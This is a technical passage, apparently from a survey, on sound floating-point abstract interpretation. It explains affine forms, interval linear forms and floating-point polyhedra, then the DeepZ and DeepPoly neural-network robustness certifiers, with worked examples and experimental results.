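Their example sets y = 0.75x and z = x − y in double precision, with x in [0, 2]. The real part of z is 0.25 + 0.25ε₁, so it lies in [0, 0.5]. The multiplication contributes an error of up to 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶. The subtraction contributes none, because the difference between two floating-point numbers within a factor of two of each other is exactly representable (Sterbenz's theorem). Fluctuat can apply the theorem because the affine forms preserve the ratio between x and y. Intervals alone give z the range [−1.5, 2] and can't establish the theorem's condition, so the error bound triples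 to 3.33 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Fluctuat also accounts for its own rounding errors. It computes with floating-point numbers of adjustable precision, rounds intervals outward, and uses separate noise terms to track the errors in its affine coefficients. Those terms show how much of a bound's width comes from the analysis rather than the program.

The analysis thus covers both sources of rounding, for the order of operations in the source code, except at branches. Fluctuat assumes that the real and floating-point executions take the same branch at every test. If it finds that they might not, it follows the floating-point execution and warns the user, and Goubault and Putot acknowledge that the error bounds can then be unsound. A ReLU written as a test on the sign of its input would raise this problem whenever the input can be close to zero. The consequences are mild, because ReLU's two branches give the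 same value at zero and ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs.

Fluctuat needed moderate time and memory on industrial code. It analyzed about 10,000 lines of navigation software in 33 seconds with 20 MB of memory, while an 800-line monitoring program took 188 seconds. The gain in precision over intervals also varied. In the 2006 tests, affine forms narrowed the range computed for a second-order filter from ±2.5 × 10¹² to [−0.0001, 1.01], but on a 576-line industrial sample both methods returned [6.523, 6.524].

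### Noise symbols compared with interval coefficients

The assignment Z = X ⊖ (0.25 ⊗ X), worked through above with interval coefficients, shows how the two representations differ. Take X in [−1, 1] again, so X = ε₁, and let each operation have the same error bound as in Miné's rules, with δ = 2⁻²³. Leaving out underflow and terms in δ², a new symbol for each rounding gives

- 0.25 ⊗ X = 0.25ε₁ + 0.25δε₂;
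- Z = 0.75ε₁ − 0.25δε₂ + 0.75δε₃.

The rounding errors add up to δ, while Miné's form, [0.75 − 1.5δ, 0.75 + 1.5δ]X, allows 1.5δ. The gap comes mostly from Miné's rule for subtraction rather than from the representation. The rule bounds the rounding error by the combined size of the operands, 1.25, although the size of their difference, 0.75, would have been enough.

The representation matters when the program applies the same step again, to Z. With noise symbols, Z − 0.25Z multiplies the coefficients of ε₂ and ε₃ by 0.75, so the old errors shrink with the value. Subtracting a quarter of an interval coefficient [c − w, c + w] from itself increases its half-width from w to 1.25w, because interval subtraction treats the two occurrences of the uncertainty as independent. Including the new roundings, the error after two steps is 1.5δ with symbols and 3δ with interval coefficients. After ten steps,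 it is about 0.75δ and 28δ, respectively.

Goubault and Putot studied this loop in 2006 with a general factor a in place of 0.25. With noise symbols, the error after n steps is n(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹δ, which tends to zero. When they kept the error as a plain interval, it grew by a factor of 1 + a per step, and in their plot it dominated the result after about 120 iterations.

With interval coefficients, the growth on this loop occurs only if the analyzer substitutes stored forms all the way back to the first X. If it instead expresses each step in terms of the latest value, the coefficient starts near 0.75 every time and the range of X shrinks as it should. Noise symbols cancel without the analyzer having to make this choice.

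An advantage of interval coefficients is that the error they describe is proportional to the variable. If a later test restricts X to values below 0.001, Miné's form reduces the rounding error in Z to 0.0015δ plus underflow. The symbols ε₂ and ε₃ have fixed coefficients, so their error remains δ. Goubault and Putot note that an affine form cannot express an error proportional to another affine form, so they cover the error's whole range with one symbol.

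Storing only absolute error bounds can make an analysis much less precise. In *A Reduced Product of Absolute and Relative Error Bounds for Floating-point Analysis*, Jacquemin, Putot and Védrine consider t/(t + 1) in double precision with t between 0 and 999. The rounding error of t + 1 is largest when t is near 999, but an analysis that stores only an absolute bound combines that error with the smallest denominator, 1, which occurs at t = 0. Tracking a relative bound as well made the final error bound 340 times tighter, even though they used only intervals.

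An interval linear form needs two numbers per program variable and two for the constant, however many operations produced it. An affine form needs one number per symbol, so it grows with the length of the computation if every rounding adds a symbol. Adding two affine forms takes time proportional to the number of symbols, and multiplying them takes time proportional to its square. A weighted sum of 100 inputs involves 199 roundings, so a layer of 100 such neurons could create 19,900 symbols. Symbols that appear in only one variable's form can be merged into one symbol per variable without loss, which leaves 100 for the layer. Merging symbols that several variables share is also sound, but it discards the relation between those variables.

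Miné saw another advantage in interval linear forms. Because they refer to program variables, an analyzer can use them across joins and loops and pass them to other relational domains. He considered this impossible with affine arithmetic, although Goubault and Putot did define an approximate join for affine forms. The advantage matters less for a feedforward network, which has no loops and lets an analyzer treat each activation as a single operation instead of a branch.

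In 2011 Goubault and Putot compared the two approaches on the expanded form of (x − 1)⁴, with x in [0, 1] and single precision. The true range over the reals is [0, 1]. Linearization with polyhedra returned about [−3.00, 5.75] for the machine value. Fluctuat returned [−1.70, 2.25] for the real value and an error of at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The difference comes almost entirely from how each method approximates products of variables, not from rounding. Fluctuat's separate error term also bounds the distance between the real and the machine result, which the polyhedra do not.

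### Why exact polyhedra become expensive

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, each of which may involve any number of variables. Polyhedra can therefore express the three-variable relation that the rate limiter requires, which octagons cannot. Libraries such as NewPolka store the coefficients as exact fractions, and Miné warned in 2004 that these could grow unmanageably large.

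Linearized floating-point code worsens the growth of coefficients in polyhedra. The rate limiter's assignment R = X ⊖ S has coefficients 1 ± 2⁻²³ and a constant term of ±2⁻¹⁴⁹, whose denominator takes 150 bits. Eliminating a variable from two inequalities multiplies their coefficients, which can roughly double the number of digits. Five successive eliminations could turn 24-bit coefficients into numbers of almost 800 bits.

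*A Sound Floating-Point Polyhedra Abstract Domain* (Chen, Miné and Cousot, 2008) replaces the rational coefficients of the inequalities with double-precision numbers. The inequalities still describe a set of points with exact real coordinates. Rounding occurs only when the method computes new inequalities, and the method has to ensure that this rounding never excludes a point that belongs in the set.

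Most libraries store a polyhedron twice, as a list of inequalities and as a list of vertices and rays, because some operations are easier on one list and some on the other. Converting between them can take exponential time and space. A box in 20 dimensions, for example, has 40 inequalities and over a million vertices. Chen and colleagues store only the inequalities, as Simon and King had proposed in 2005. Every operation then relies on two procedures, eliminating a variable and maximizing a linear expression:

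- For an assignment x := e, the analyzer adds the equation x′ = e, eliminates the old x, and renames x′ to x.
- To join two polyhedra where branches meet, it writes each point of their convex hull as a weighted combination of a point from each, then eliminates the auxiliary variables.
- To test whether a polyhedron satisfies an inequality, it maximizes the left side over the polyhedron and compares the result with the right side.

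### Eliminating a variable soundly

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable x by pairing each inequality in which x has a positive coefficient with each in which it has a negative one. It scales each pair so that adding the two inequalities cancels x. In floating point, the scaling may introduce rounding errors, so x might not cancel exactly.

Chen and colleagues solve this by dividing each inequality by the absolute value of its coefficient of x. A number divided by itself is exactly 1, even in floating point, so x ends up with coefficients 1 and −1 and cancels. The other divisions may round, so the method computes them as intervals with outward rounding, which produces an inequality with interval coefficients.

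The domain stores only plain numbers, so a final step adapts Miné's conversion for use on inequalities. It replaces each interval coefficient with a single number and increases the right-hand side to cover the difference, rounding up. For instance, with x and y in [−10, 5], replacing [0, 2] with 1 in the inequality [0, 2]x + y ≤ 2 adds 1 × 10 to the right-hand side and gives x + y ≤ 12. The new inequality admits points such as (5, 5), which the original excludes for every coefficient in [0, 2].

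The loss depends on the variables' ranges and can be total. An example is eliminating x from 3x + y ≤ 10 and −7x + y ≤ 10, where x and y are at most 10 but have no lower bound. Division produces the coefficients 1/3 and 1/7 for y, neither of which is exactly representable in floating point. Because |y| is unbounded, moving any uncertainty in these coefficients into the right-hand side makes that side infinite, and the inequality is lost. Multiplying the first inequality by 7 and the second by 3 instead gives 10y ≤ 100 without rounding. The method can use multiplication whenever the product of the two coefficients of x is exact, which is common in programs with small integers.

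### Rigorous bounds from an approximate solver

Linear programming solvers also round, so the maximum or minimum they report may be slightly wrong. Exact solvers exist but are slow. Chen and colleagues use a correction by Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), which derives a guaranteed bound from an approximate solution.

Suppose the problem is to minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b. If a vector y has no positive entries and satisfies Aᵀy = c, then every permitted x satisfies cᵀx = yᵀAx ≥ yᵀb, so yᵀb is a lower bound. A solver returns a y that satisfies the equation only approximately, with a remainder r = Aᵀy − c. The inequality then becomes

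cᵀx ≥ yᵀb − rᵀx.

The analyzer bounds rᵀx from the known ranges of the variables and evaluates everything with outward rounding.

For example, suppose we minimize x subject to −3x ≤ −1, with x in [0, 10]. The true minimum is 1/3, and the exact y is −1/3. If the solver returns y = −0.334, then yᵀb is 0.334, which is too high to be a valid lower bound. The remainder r is 3 × 0.334 − 1 = 0.002, so rᵀx is at most 0.02 and the corrected bound is 0.314, which is sound but slightly loose. If x ranged over [0, 1000], the same correction would give −1.666, which is useless because x is already known to be at least 0.

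With such bounds, a test for whether an inequality holds can return "yes" or "don't know". This is enough for soundness, but redundant inequalities accumulate because the analyzer can't prove them redundant. Chen and colleagues point out that an uncorrected solver is acceptable for removing them, since deleting an inequality, even a necessary one, only enlarges the polyhedron. To recover precision, they tighten the variables' ranges between operations. After each join, they also restore any inequality of one polyhedron that provably holds for the other.

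The domain covers both sources of rounding. Miné's linearization accounts for the program's rounding, following the order of operations in the source code, and the two corrected procedures account for the analyzer's own rounding.

### Experiments with floating-point polyhedra

Chen and colleagues compared their prototype, FPPol, with NewPolka on a 2.4 GHz PC. Both found identical invariants on six integer programs, but FPPol was three to five times slower, taking 13 to 76 milliseconds. Exact fractions take little computation when the numbers are small, while FPPol has to solve hundreds or thousands of linear programs.

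The order reversed on floating-point code. The main test was a version of the rate limiter with D in [1, 16] and the output Y initially in [−M, M]. The widening delay is the number of passes through the loop before the analyzer starts widening.

| Program | Widening delay | FPPol | NewPolka | FPPol's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical example without a loop | 1 | 17 ms | 31 ms | same, up to rounding |
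| Rate limiter, M = 128 | 3 | 125 ms | 394 ms | same, up to rounding |
| Rate limiter, M = 128 | 4 | 227 ms | 809 ms | tighter |
| Rate limiter, M = 128.000047683 | 6 | 510 ms | 1,889 ms | same, up to rounding |
| Rate limiter, M = 128.000047683 | 7 | 238 ms | 2,435 ms | tighter |
| Rate limiter, M = 128.000047684 | 1 | 57 ms | 116 ms | same, up to rounding |

FPPol was between 1.8 and 10 times faster. It also proved that |Y| never exceeds about 128.000047684. The bound over the reals is 128, and octagons cannot prove a bound below 144.00005.

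In two rows, FPPol's rounded analysis found a stronger result than NewPolka's exact one. NewPolka proved the bound only when M already equalled it. Starting from 128.000047683, it failed even with widening delayed for 100 passes, which took 413 seconds. Chen and colleagues attribute FPPol's success to its rounding, which slightly enlarges the polyhedron on each pass, helping it stabilize sooner. Miné deliberately enlarges unstable bounds, which has a similar effect.

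Soundness seems to have added little to the analysis time. The solver took more than 85% of that time on floating-point programs, and a floating-point version without guaranteed soundness would have to solve the same linear programs. Chen and colleagues infer the small overhead from these time shares and did not time such a version. Over three quarters of the solver calls on these programs were for removing redundant inequalities. The solver often reported numerical instability, because rounding terms put tiny coefficients next to large ones. The prototype works around this by moving the extreme terms into the constant, which loses some precision.

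These programs are very small, and Chen and colleagues leave large ones to future work. Goubault and Putot put the practical limit for polyhedra between a few tens of variables and about a hundred, but they had run affine forms on programs with around a thousand variables.

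## DeepZ: zonotopes for neural networks

A small image classifier has thousands of neurons, far more variables than general polyhedra can handle. Zonotopes scale further because computing a layer's weighted sums only requires multiplying and adding their coefficients. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) used them to analyze convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. In one example, the paper's analyzer proved in a single run that a network still recognizes an image of the digit 8 however one brightens its 84 lightest pixels, which covers more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images.

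AI2 describes a network as a sequence of affine maps, some of which apply only under a condition. It treats ReLU as a branch, one neuron at a time. If the neuron's input is at least zero, all values stay the same; otherwise, that neuron becomes 0. The branch cuts the zonotope in two, and the analyzer must join the results. Their union is generally not a zonotope, so the join adds spurious points.

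Later that year, Singh, Gehr and colleagues argued in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that this join made AI2 slow and imprecise. Their analyzer, DeepZ, keeps the zonotopes but replaces the branch with a formula designed for ReLU. It also handles sigmoid and tanh activation functions, which AI2 did not.

### The ReLU transformer

Let x̂ be the affine form of a neuron's input x, and let [l, u] be its range. The output is exactly x̂ if l > 0 and exactly 0 if u ≤ 0.

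If the range crosses zero, the graph of ReLU has a corner that no affine form can follow. DeepZ encloses the graph between two parallel lines:

λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ λx + h.

For any slope λ between 0 and 1, the lower line stays below the graph and touches it at 0. The gap between them is −λx to the left of 0 and (1 − λ)x to the right, so it is largest at one of the endpoints. The height h must therefore be at least the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u.

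Over [l, u], the two lines bound a parallelogram of area (u − l)h, and DeepZ chooses the slope that makes this area smallest. As λ grows, −λl increases and (1 − λ)u decreases, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This gives

λ = u/(u − l) and h = −ul/(u − l).

The output follows the line halfway between the two, and one new noise symbol covers the distance to either side:

ŷ = λx̂ + μ + μ·ε_new, where μ = h/2 = −ul/(2(u − l)).

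For an input in [−1, 2], x̂ = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁, λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3. The output is

ŷ = (2/3)(0.5 + 1.5ε₁) + 1/3 + (1/3)ε₂ = 2/3 + ε₁ + (1/3)ε₂.

DeepZ's form for y has the range [−2/3, 2], although ReLU never returns a negative number. A slope of 0 would give the exact range, [0, 2], but the output would then share no symbol with the input, and the analysis would lose the relation between them. For example, the true range of y − x is [0, 1]. DeepZ's form gives [−2/3, 1], while the form with slope 0 gives [−2, 3]. Later layers combine many neurons that depend on the same inputs, so keeping the relation can matter more than a tight range for each neuron.

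A reviewer of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, the DeepZ paper published at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2018, asked why the enclosure of the ReLU graph had to be a parallelogram. The triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) also contains the graph and has exactly half the area. However, a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and so is its projection onto any two variables, which rules out a triangle. DeepZ accepts the larger area so that every neuron remains an affine form.

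The formula changes only the output neuron's affine form and takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. Minimizing the volume of the whole zonotope is also possible, but Singh and colleagues rejected it as too computationally intensive.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. On any range [l, u], its slope is therefore smallest at one of the endpoints. DeepZ uses that smallest slope:

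λ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u)).

The curve is at least this steep throughout the range, so σ(x) − λx never decreases. It is smallest at l and largest at u, which puts the curve between a line of slope λ through its left endpoint and a parallel line through its right endpoint. The output form is

ŷ = λx̂ + μ₁ + μ₂·ε_new, with

- μ₁ = ½(σ(u) + σ(l) − λ(u + l));
- μ₂ = ½(σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l)).

On [−1, 2] this gives approximately 0.105x̂ + 0.522 + 0.148ε_new. Its range is [σ(−1), σ(2)], about [0.269, 0.881], so the sigmoid transformer preserves the exact output range, while the ReLU transformer does not. In the published formula for μ₂, the factor ½ applies only to the first term. Read literally, the formula gives a magnitude of about 0.144 on this input interval, which is too small to cover the curve's endpoints.

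The same formulas hold for tanh, which is also S-shaped, with tanh in place of σ. Both functions need a new noise symbol for every neuron whose input is not a single value, while ReLU needs one only when the input range crosses zero.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a procedure that automatically proves such rules sound, and applies it to DeepZ's transformer. The proof covers the transformer as written in the specification language ConstraintFlow, so it does not rule out a bug in DeepZ's C code.

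### Interval coefficients and outward rounding

The slope 2/3 and the offset 1/3 have no exact binary representation, so the analyzer has to round them. Rounding a coefficient of an affine form upward is unsound, as the example of w = 2ε and z = ε showed. Taylor1+ rounds to the nearest number and covers the error with a new noise symbol. DeepZ instead replaces every coefficient with an interval:

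x̂ = [α₀, β₀] + [α₁, β₁]ε₁ + … + [αₙ, βₙ]εₙ.

If the coefficient of z becomes [1, 1.1], then w − z is [0.9, 1]ε, which still covers the true range of [−1, 1].

Outward rounding applies to all operations on these intervals. In a weighted sum, the analyzer multiplies each interval by a weight and adds the results symbol by symbol. For ReLU, Singh and colleagues give the rounded formula explicitly:

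ŷ = [λ_l, λ_u]·x̂ + [μ_l, μ_u] + [μ_l, μ_u]·ε_new,

where the subscripts l and u mark the values rounded down and up.

In double precision, the two neighbours of 2/3 are 2⁻⁵³ apart. Multiplying the interval between them by 1.5 and rounding outward gives [1 − 2⁻⁵³, 1 + 2⁻⁵²] as the coefficient of ε₁ in the example, where exact arithmetic gives 1. This is sound because the exact slope, offset and coefficients of x̂ all lie in their intervals, so the exact coefficients of ŷ do too.

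Interval coefficients also keep the forms short, because rounding creates no new symbols. A layer of 100 neurons adds at most 100 new symbols, one for each ReLU whose input can have either sign. But each coefficient takes two numbers instead of one, and rounding errors can no longer cancel in later layers.

### Rounding terms for the network's own arithmetic

Rounding the coefficients outward covers the analyzer's own errors. The network also rounds each product and each partial sum, so the enclosure must be wider still. Singh and colleagues write only that they add "suitable error values", referring to Miné's 2004 paper, and give no formula for a weighted sum. Urban and Miné likewise describe DeepZ's transformers as made sound by Miné's method. Only the code in *ELINA*, ETH Zurich's open-source library that contains DeepZ's abstract domain, can show exactly which terms the analyzer adds.

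Miné's rules fit DeepZ's representation without any change. An interval affine form is an interval linear form in which noise symbols take the place of program variables. For example, let a network add x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5ε₂ in single precision, and write δ for 2⁻²³ and m for the smallest positive number. Miné's addition rule gives

[0.5 − 0.5δ − m, 0.5 + 0.5δ + m] + [0.5 − 0.5δ, 0.5 + 0.5δ]ε₁ + [0.5 − 0.5δ, 0.5 + 0.5δ]ε₂.

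The largest possible exact sum is 1.5, and the form allows up to 1.5 + 1.5δ + m.

ReLU needs no such term, because max(0, x) returns one of its two arguments without rounding. This also avoids the difficulty Fluctuat has when the real and floating-point executions might take different branches.

Soundness is less clear for the sigmoid. Singh and colleagues round its constants outward and add an error for the non-associativity of addition, but again give no formula for that error. A network computes eˣ with a software library, and the IEEE standard of 1985 does not specify how accurate that function must be. Their theorem has no separate term for the library's error.

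Singh and colleagues say their treatment covers different rounding modes and the failure of associativity and distributivity. Miné's rules do cover both, but only for the summation order from which the analyzer derives the form, as the sum of 1, 1, 1 and 2⁵³ showed. The DeepZ paper specifies neither the summation order nor the network's number format. Miné's method therefore supports a guarantee only for networks that add in the order the analyzer assumed. Later tests of DeepZ examined networks that add in a different order.

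### Results in 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of the MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) datasets. For each image, they used DeepZ to try to prove that the network's classification stays the same when every pixel changes by at most ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They ran the convolutional and residual networks on a 14-core processor with 512 GB of memory, with a limit of 10 minutes per run. Their results for the largest networks were as follows.

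| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

At the time, DeepZ's developers knew of no more scalable system that certified robustness with a floating-point guarantee. In the ConvBig rows, the average running time rises from 5 to 17 seconds as ε increases, because more neurons have input ranges that cross zero and each of these neurons adds a noise symbol to the analysis.

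All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make networks provably robust. A NIPS reviewer stressed that such networks are much easier to verify than others. Singh and colleagues also tested networks trained in other ways, including a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units trained against simulated attacks. DeepZ verified 95% of the properties on that network at ε = 0.04.

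DeepZ's results also depended on the activation function. On a medium-sized convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it verified 82% of the properties with sigmoid and 33% with tanh. Another reviewer asked whether low figures for tanh meant that those networks were less robust or only harder to verify. Attacking the same images would have helped to answer this, because no sound verifier can certify an image on which an attack succeeds. The published paper reports no such attacks.

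On a ReLU network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and considerably more precise. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a method based on linear bounds that does not guarantee soundness under floating-point rounding. A reviewer asked for a comparison with a version of DeepZ that ignored rounding, to show how much precision DeepZ loses by accounting for it, but the published experiments do not include one.

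### ERAN and its solver exception

DeepZ became part of ETH Zurich's *ERAN*, a toolkit that also incorporates AI2 and the later analyzers DeepPoly and GPUPoly. ETH Zurich describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the solver used in two of its modes, RefineZono and RefinePoly. These modes tighten the bounds that DeepZ and DeepPoly compute, using linear programming or mixed-integer linear programming. A mixed-integer program can represent ReLU exactly by using a variable restricted to 0 or 1 to select the active branch.

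ERAN passes these programs to Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in floating point. If Gurobi returns a bound that is slightly too tight, the error can spread through the rest of the analysis. Suppose a neuron's input can reach 10⁻⁷, but the solver reports a maximum of 0. The ReLU rule would then set the output to exactly 0, and outward rounding in later layers would start from a set that already excludes some values the neuron can output.

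The correction that Chen and colleagues used addresses this problem for linear programs. A mixed-integer solver also splits the problem into cases and discards some as irrelevant, so every discarded case would need a guaranteed bound too. Jia and Rinard obtained 82 false guarantees from MIPVerify, which shows that the risk is real for verifiers that rely on such solvers.

ETH Zurich's exception covers only the two refinement modes, but the same reasoning applies when ERAN runs DeepZ or DeepPoly with the option for complete verification. This option uses the domain's bounds in a mixed-integer program, so the verdict also depends on the solver, even though ETH Zurich describes the selected domain as floating-point sound.

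## DeepPoly: one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron

DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines because a zonotope has to be symmetric. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) removed that restriction in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Their analyzer, DeepPoly, gives every neuron one lower and one upper linear bound, which can have different slopes.

DeepPoly uses a restricted form of the polyhedra that Chen and colleagues adapted to floating point. A polyhedron can be described by any number of linear inequalities, but DeepPoly allows exactly two per neuron. Its developers ran it on networks with up to 88,500 hidden units.

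### Four bounds per neuron

DeepPoly splits each neuron into two values, the weighted sum and the result of the activation function. It numbers all the values in the order in which the network computes them. For each value xᵢ it stores

- a lower and an upper linear bound, Aᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Bᵢ(x), each of the form v + Σ wⱼxⱼ with j < i;
- a lower and an upper numerical bound, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

The condition j < i lets a linear bound refer only to earlier values. DeepZ instead writes every neuron in terms of noise symbols. In this respect DeepPoly is closer to Miné's interval linear forms, which refer to program variables.

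The enclosed set consists of all points (x₁, …, xₙ) that satisfy the linear bounds. The numerical bounds add no information, but they save time because the ReLU transformer can look up its input range instead of recomputing it. The analysis must maintain the invariant that every point satisfying the linear bounds also lies within the numerical ones.

### The ReLU transformer

Let y = ReLU(x), with x in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, both linear bounds on y are x, and if u ≤ 0, both are 0. DeepPoly loses no precision in either case.

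If the range crosses zero, the smallest convex set around the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is the line

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which DeepPoly uses as the upper bound. The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound. Any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 would be sound, because λx never exceeds max(0, x). Singh and colleagues consider only λ = 0 and λ = 1 and choose the one that encloses the smaller area:

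- λ = 0 gives an area of ½u(u − l), and DeepPoly uses it if u ≤ −l;
- λ = 1 gives an area of ½(−l)(u − l), and DeepPoly uses it otherwise.

For x in [−1, 2], the rule gives λ = 1, and the bounds are x ≤ y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). These bounds enclose an area of 1.5, compared with 2 for DeepZ's parallelogram and 1 for the smallest triangle. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's and equals it only when u = −l. But a smaller area at one neuron does not guarantee a tighter bound at the output, and users of ETH Zurich's ERAN can switch the area rule off.

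With λ = 1, the numerical bounds on y are [−1, 2], although ReLU never returns a negative number. A lower bound of 0 would be correct for the network but would break the invariant, because points such as x = −1, y = −0.5 satisfy both linear bounds and would lie outside the numerical ones. The soundness proof for the transformers relies on the invariant because it applies each transformer to every point in the enclosed set, including the spurious ones.

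### Why DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound

Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise for a single neuron, but the number of bounds would multiply in the next layer. Suppose a neuron adds y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂). Each has two lower bounds, so the sum has four: 0, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂.

More generally, a weighted sum with k positive weights could have 2ᵏ lower bounds, or about 10³⁰ when k is 100. Negative weights turn lower bounds into upper bounds, so k negative weights could produce 2ᵏ upper bounds. With one lower and one upper bound per neuron, every substitution produces a single new bound.

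### Backsubstitution on a small network

For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so this step loses no precision. DeepPoly then computes numerical bounds by backsubstitution, which replaces each neuron in a bound by one of its own linear bounds, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. To find an upper bound, it replaces a neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper bound and a neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower bound. For a lower bound, it does the opposite.

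Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1], and two outputs, x₁₁ and x₁₂. They want to prove that x₁₁ is always greater than x₁₂.

| Value | Definition | Linear bounds | Numerical bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] |
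| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | exact | [0, 3] |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | ReLU(x₇) | exact | [0, 3] |
| x₁₀ | ReLU(x₈) | 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | exact | [1, 5.5] |
| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | exact | [0, 2] |

The upper bound on x₇ shows the benefit. Adding the numerical bounds on x₅ and x₆ gives 4. Backsubstitution gives

x₇ ≤ (0.5x₃ + 1) + (0.5x₄ + 1) = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

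because x₂ cancels.

The numerical bounds on the outputs overlap, so they don't prove the property. From them alone, x₁₁ − x₁₂ could be as low as 1 − 2 = −1. DeepPoly therefore adds a new value, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and applies backsubstitution to it:

x₁₃ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1 = x₇ + 1 = x₅ + x₆ + 1 ≥ 1.

The two occurrences of x₁₀ cancel before the analyzer replaces either with a bound, so the loose enclosure of x₁₀ doesn't affect the result. The same procedure gives an upper bound of x₁ + 3 ≤ 4. DeepPoly concludes that x₁₃ lies in [1, 4], which proves that x₁₁ is always the greater output. The true range is [1, 3], so the lower bound, which the proof relies on, is exact.

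For a classifier with r classes, DeepPoly subtracts each of the other r − 1 classes' scores from the expected class's score. It reports the network as robust if the lower bounds of all these differences are positive.

### What backsubstitution costs and why it needs no solver

Backsubstitution is the slowest part of the analysis. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, it takes time proportional to n²L for each neuron. Singh and colleagues point out two methods that save time but lose precision. The analyzer can apply full backsubstitution to only some of the neurons, or it can stop at an intermediate layer and insert the numerical bounds there. The bounds for different neurons in a layer do not depend on each other, so the analyzer can compute them in parallel.

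Müller, Serre and colleagues describe backsubstitution as a greedy way to solve a linear program approximately in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021). The linear program minimizes or maximizes a neuron's value subject to all the inequalities stored so far. Backsubstitution picks one bound for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient and never revises the choice.

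This simplification also makes rounding errors easier to handle. DeepPoly by itself only adds, multiplies and divides coefficients, and outward rounding can control the errors of those operations. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had to correct the output of a linear programming solver, and ERAN's refinement modes depend on a solver whose results ETH Zurich does not guarantee.

### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

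For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly's numerical bounds are the function's values at l and u. Its linear bounds depend on how the function curves. Both functions are convex to the left of zero, where a line segment joining two points on the curve lies above it, and concave to the right, where the segment lies below it.

Write g for the function. DeepPoly uses two slopes, the slope of the line through both endpoints and the smaller of the two endpoint slopes:

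λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l) and λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u)).

- The lower bound passes through the left endpoint, (l, g(l)), with slope λ if l > 0 and λ′ otherwise.
- The upper bound passes through the right endpoint, (u, g(u)), with slope λ if u ≤ 0 and λ′ otherwise.

If the range crosses zero, both bounds have slope λ′, and the enclosure is the same as DeepZ's. Otherwise, one of DeepPoly's bounds is tighter. For the sigmoid on [1, 2], λ is about 0.150 and λ′ about 0.105. DeepZ uses slope λ′ for both lines, which leaves a constant vertical gap of about 0.045. DeepPoly's lower line has slope λ instead and meets the upper line at x = 2, so DeepPoly encloses half the area.

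A max pooling layer divides its inputs into groups and returns the largest value in each. If one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others in its group, that input is always the largest, and DeepPoly copies it. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower bound as the linear lower bound, and the largest of the inputs' upper bounds as a constant upper bound.

### The floating-point version

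Singh and colleagues prove that the transformers described so far are sound in real arithmetic. They acknowledge that the same transformers are unsound in floating point unless the analyzer accounts for rounding errors, and Section 4.7 of their paper gives a modified version that does.

As in DeepZ, every coefficient becomes an interval, and the analyzer rounds every interval operation outward. A real constant c becomes [c⁻, c⁺], its value rounded down and up. Each linear bound then has the form

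[v⁻, v⁺] + Σ [wⱼ⁻, wⱼ⁺]xⱼ.

The analyzer uses the lower end of this expression to bound a neuron from below and the upper end to bound it from above.

**ReLU.** The lower bound needs no change, because its slope is 0 or 1 and both are exact floating-point numbers. The upper bound becomes [ψ⁻, ψ⁺]x + [μ⁻, μ⁺], with

- [ψ⁻, ψ⁺] = u/(u − l),
- [μ⁻, μ⁺] = −lu/(u − l),

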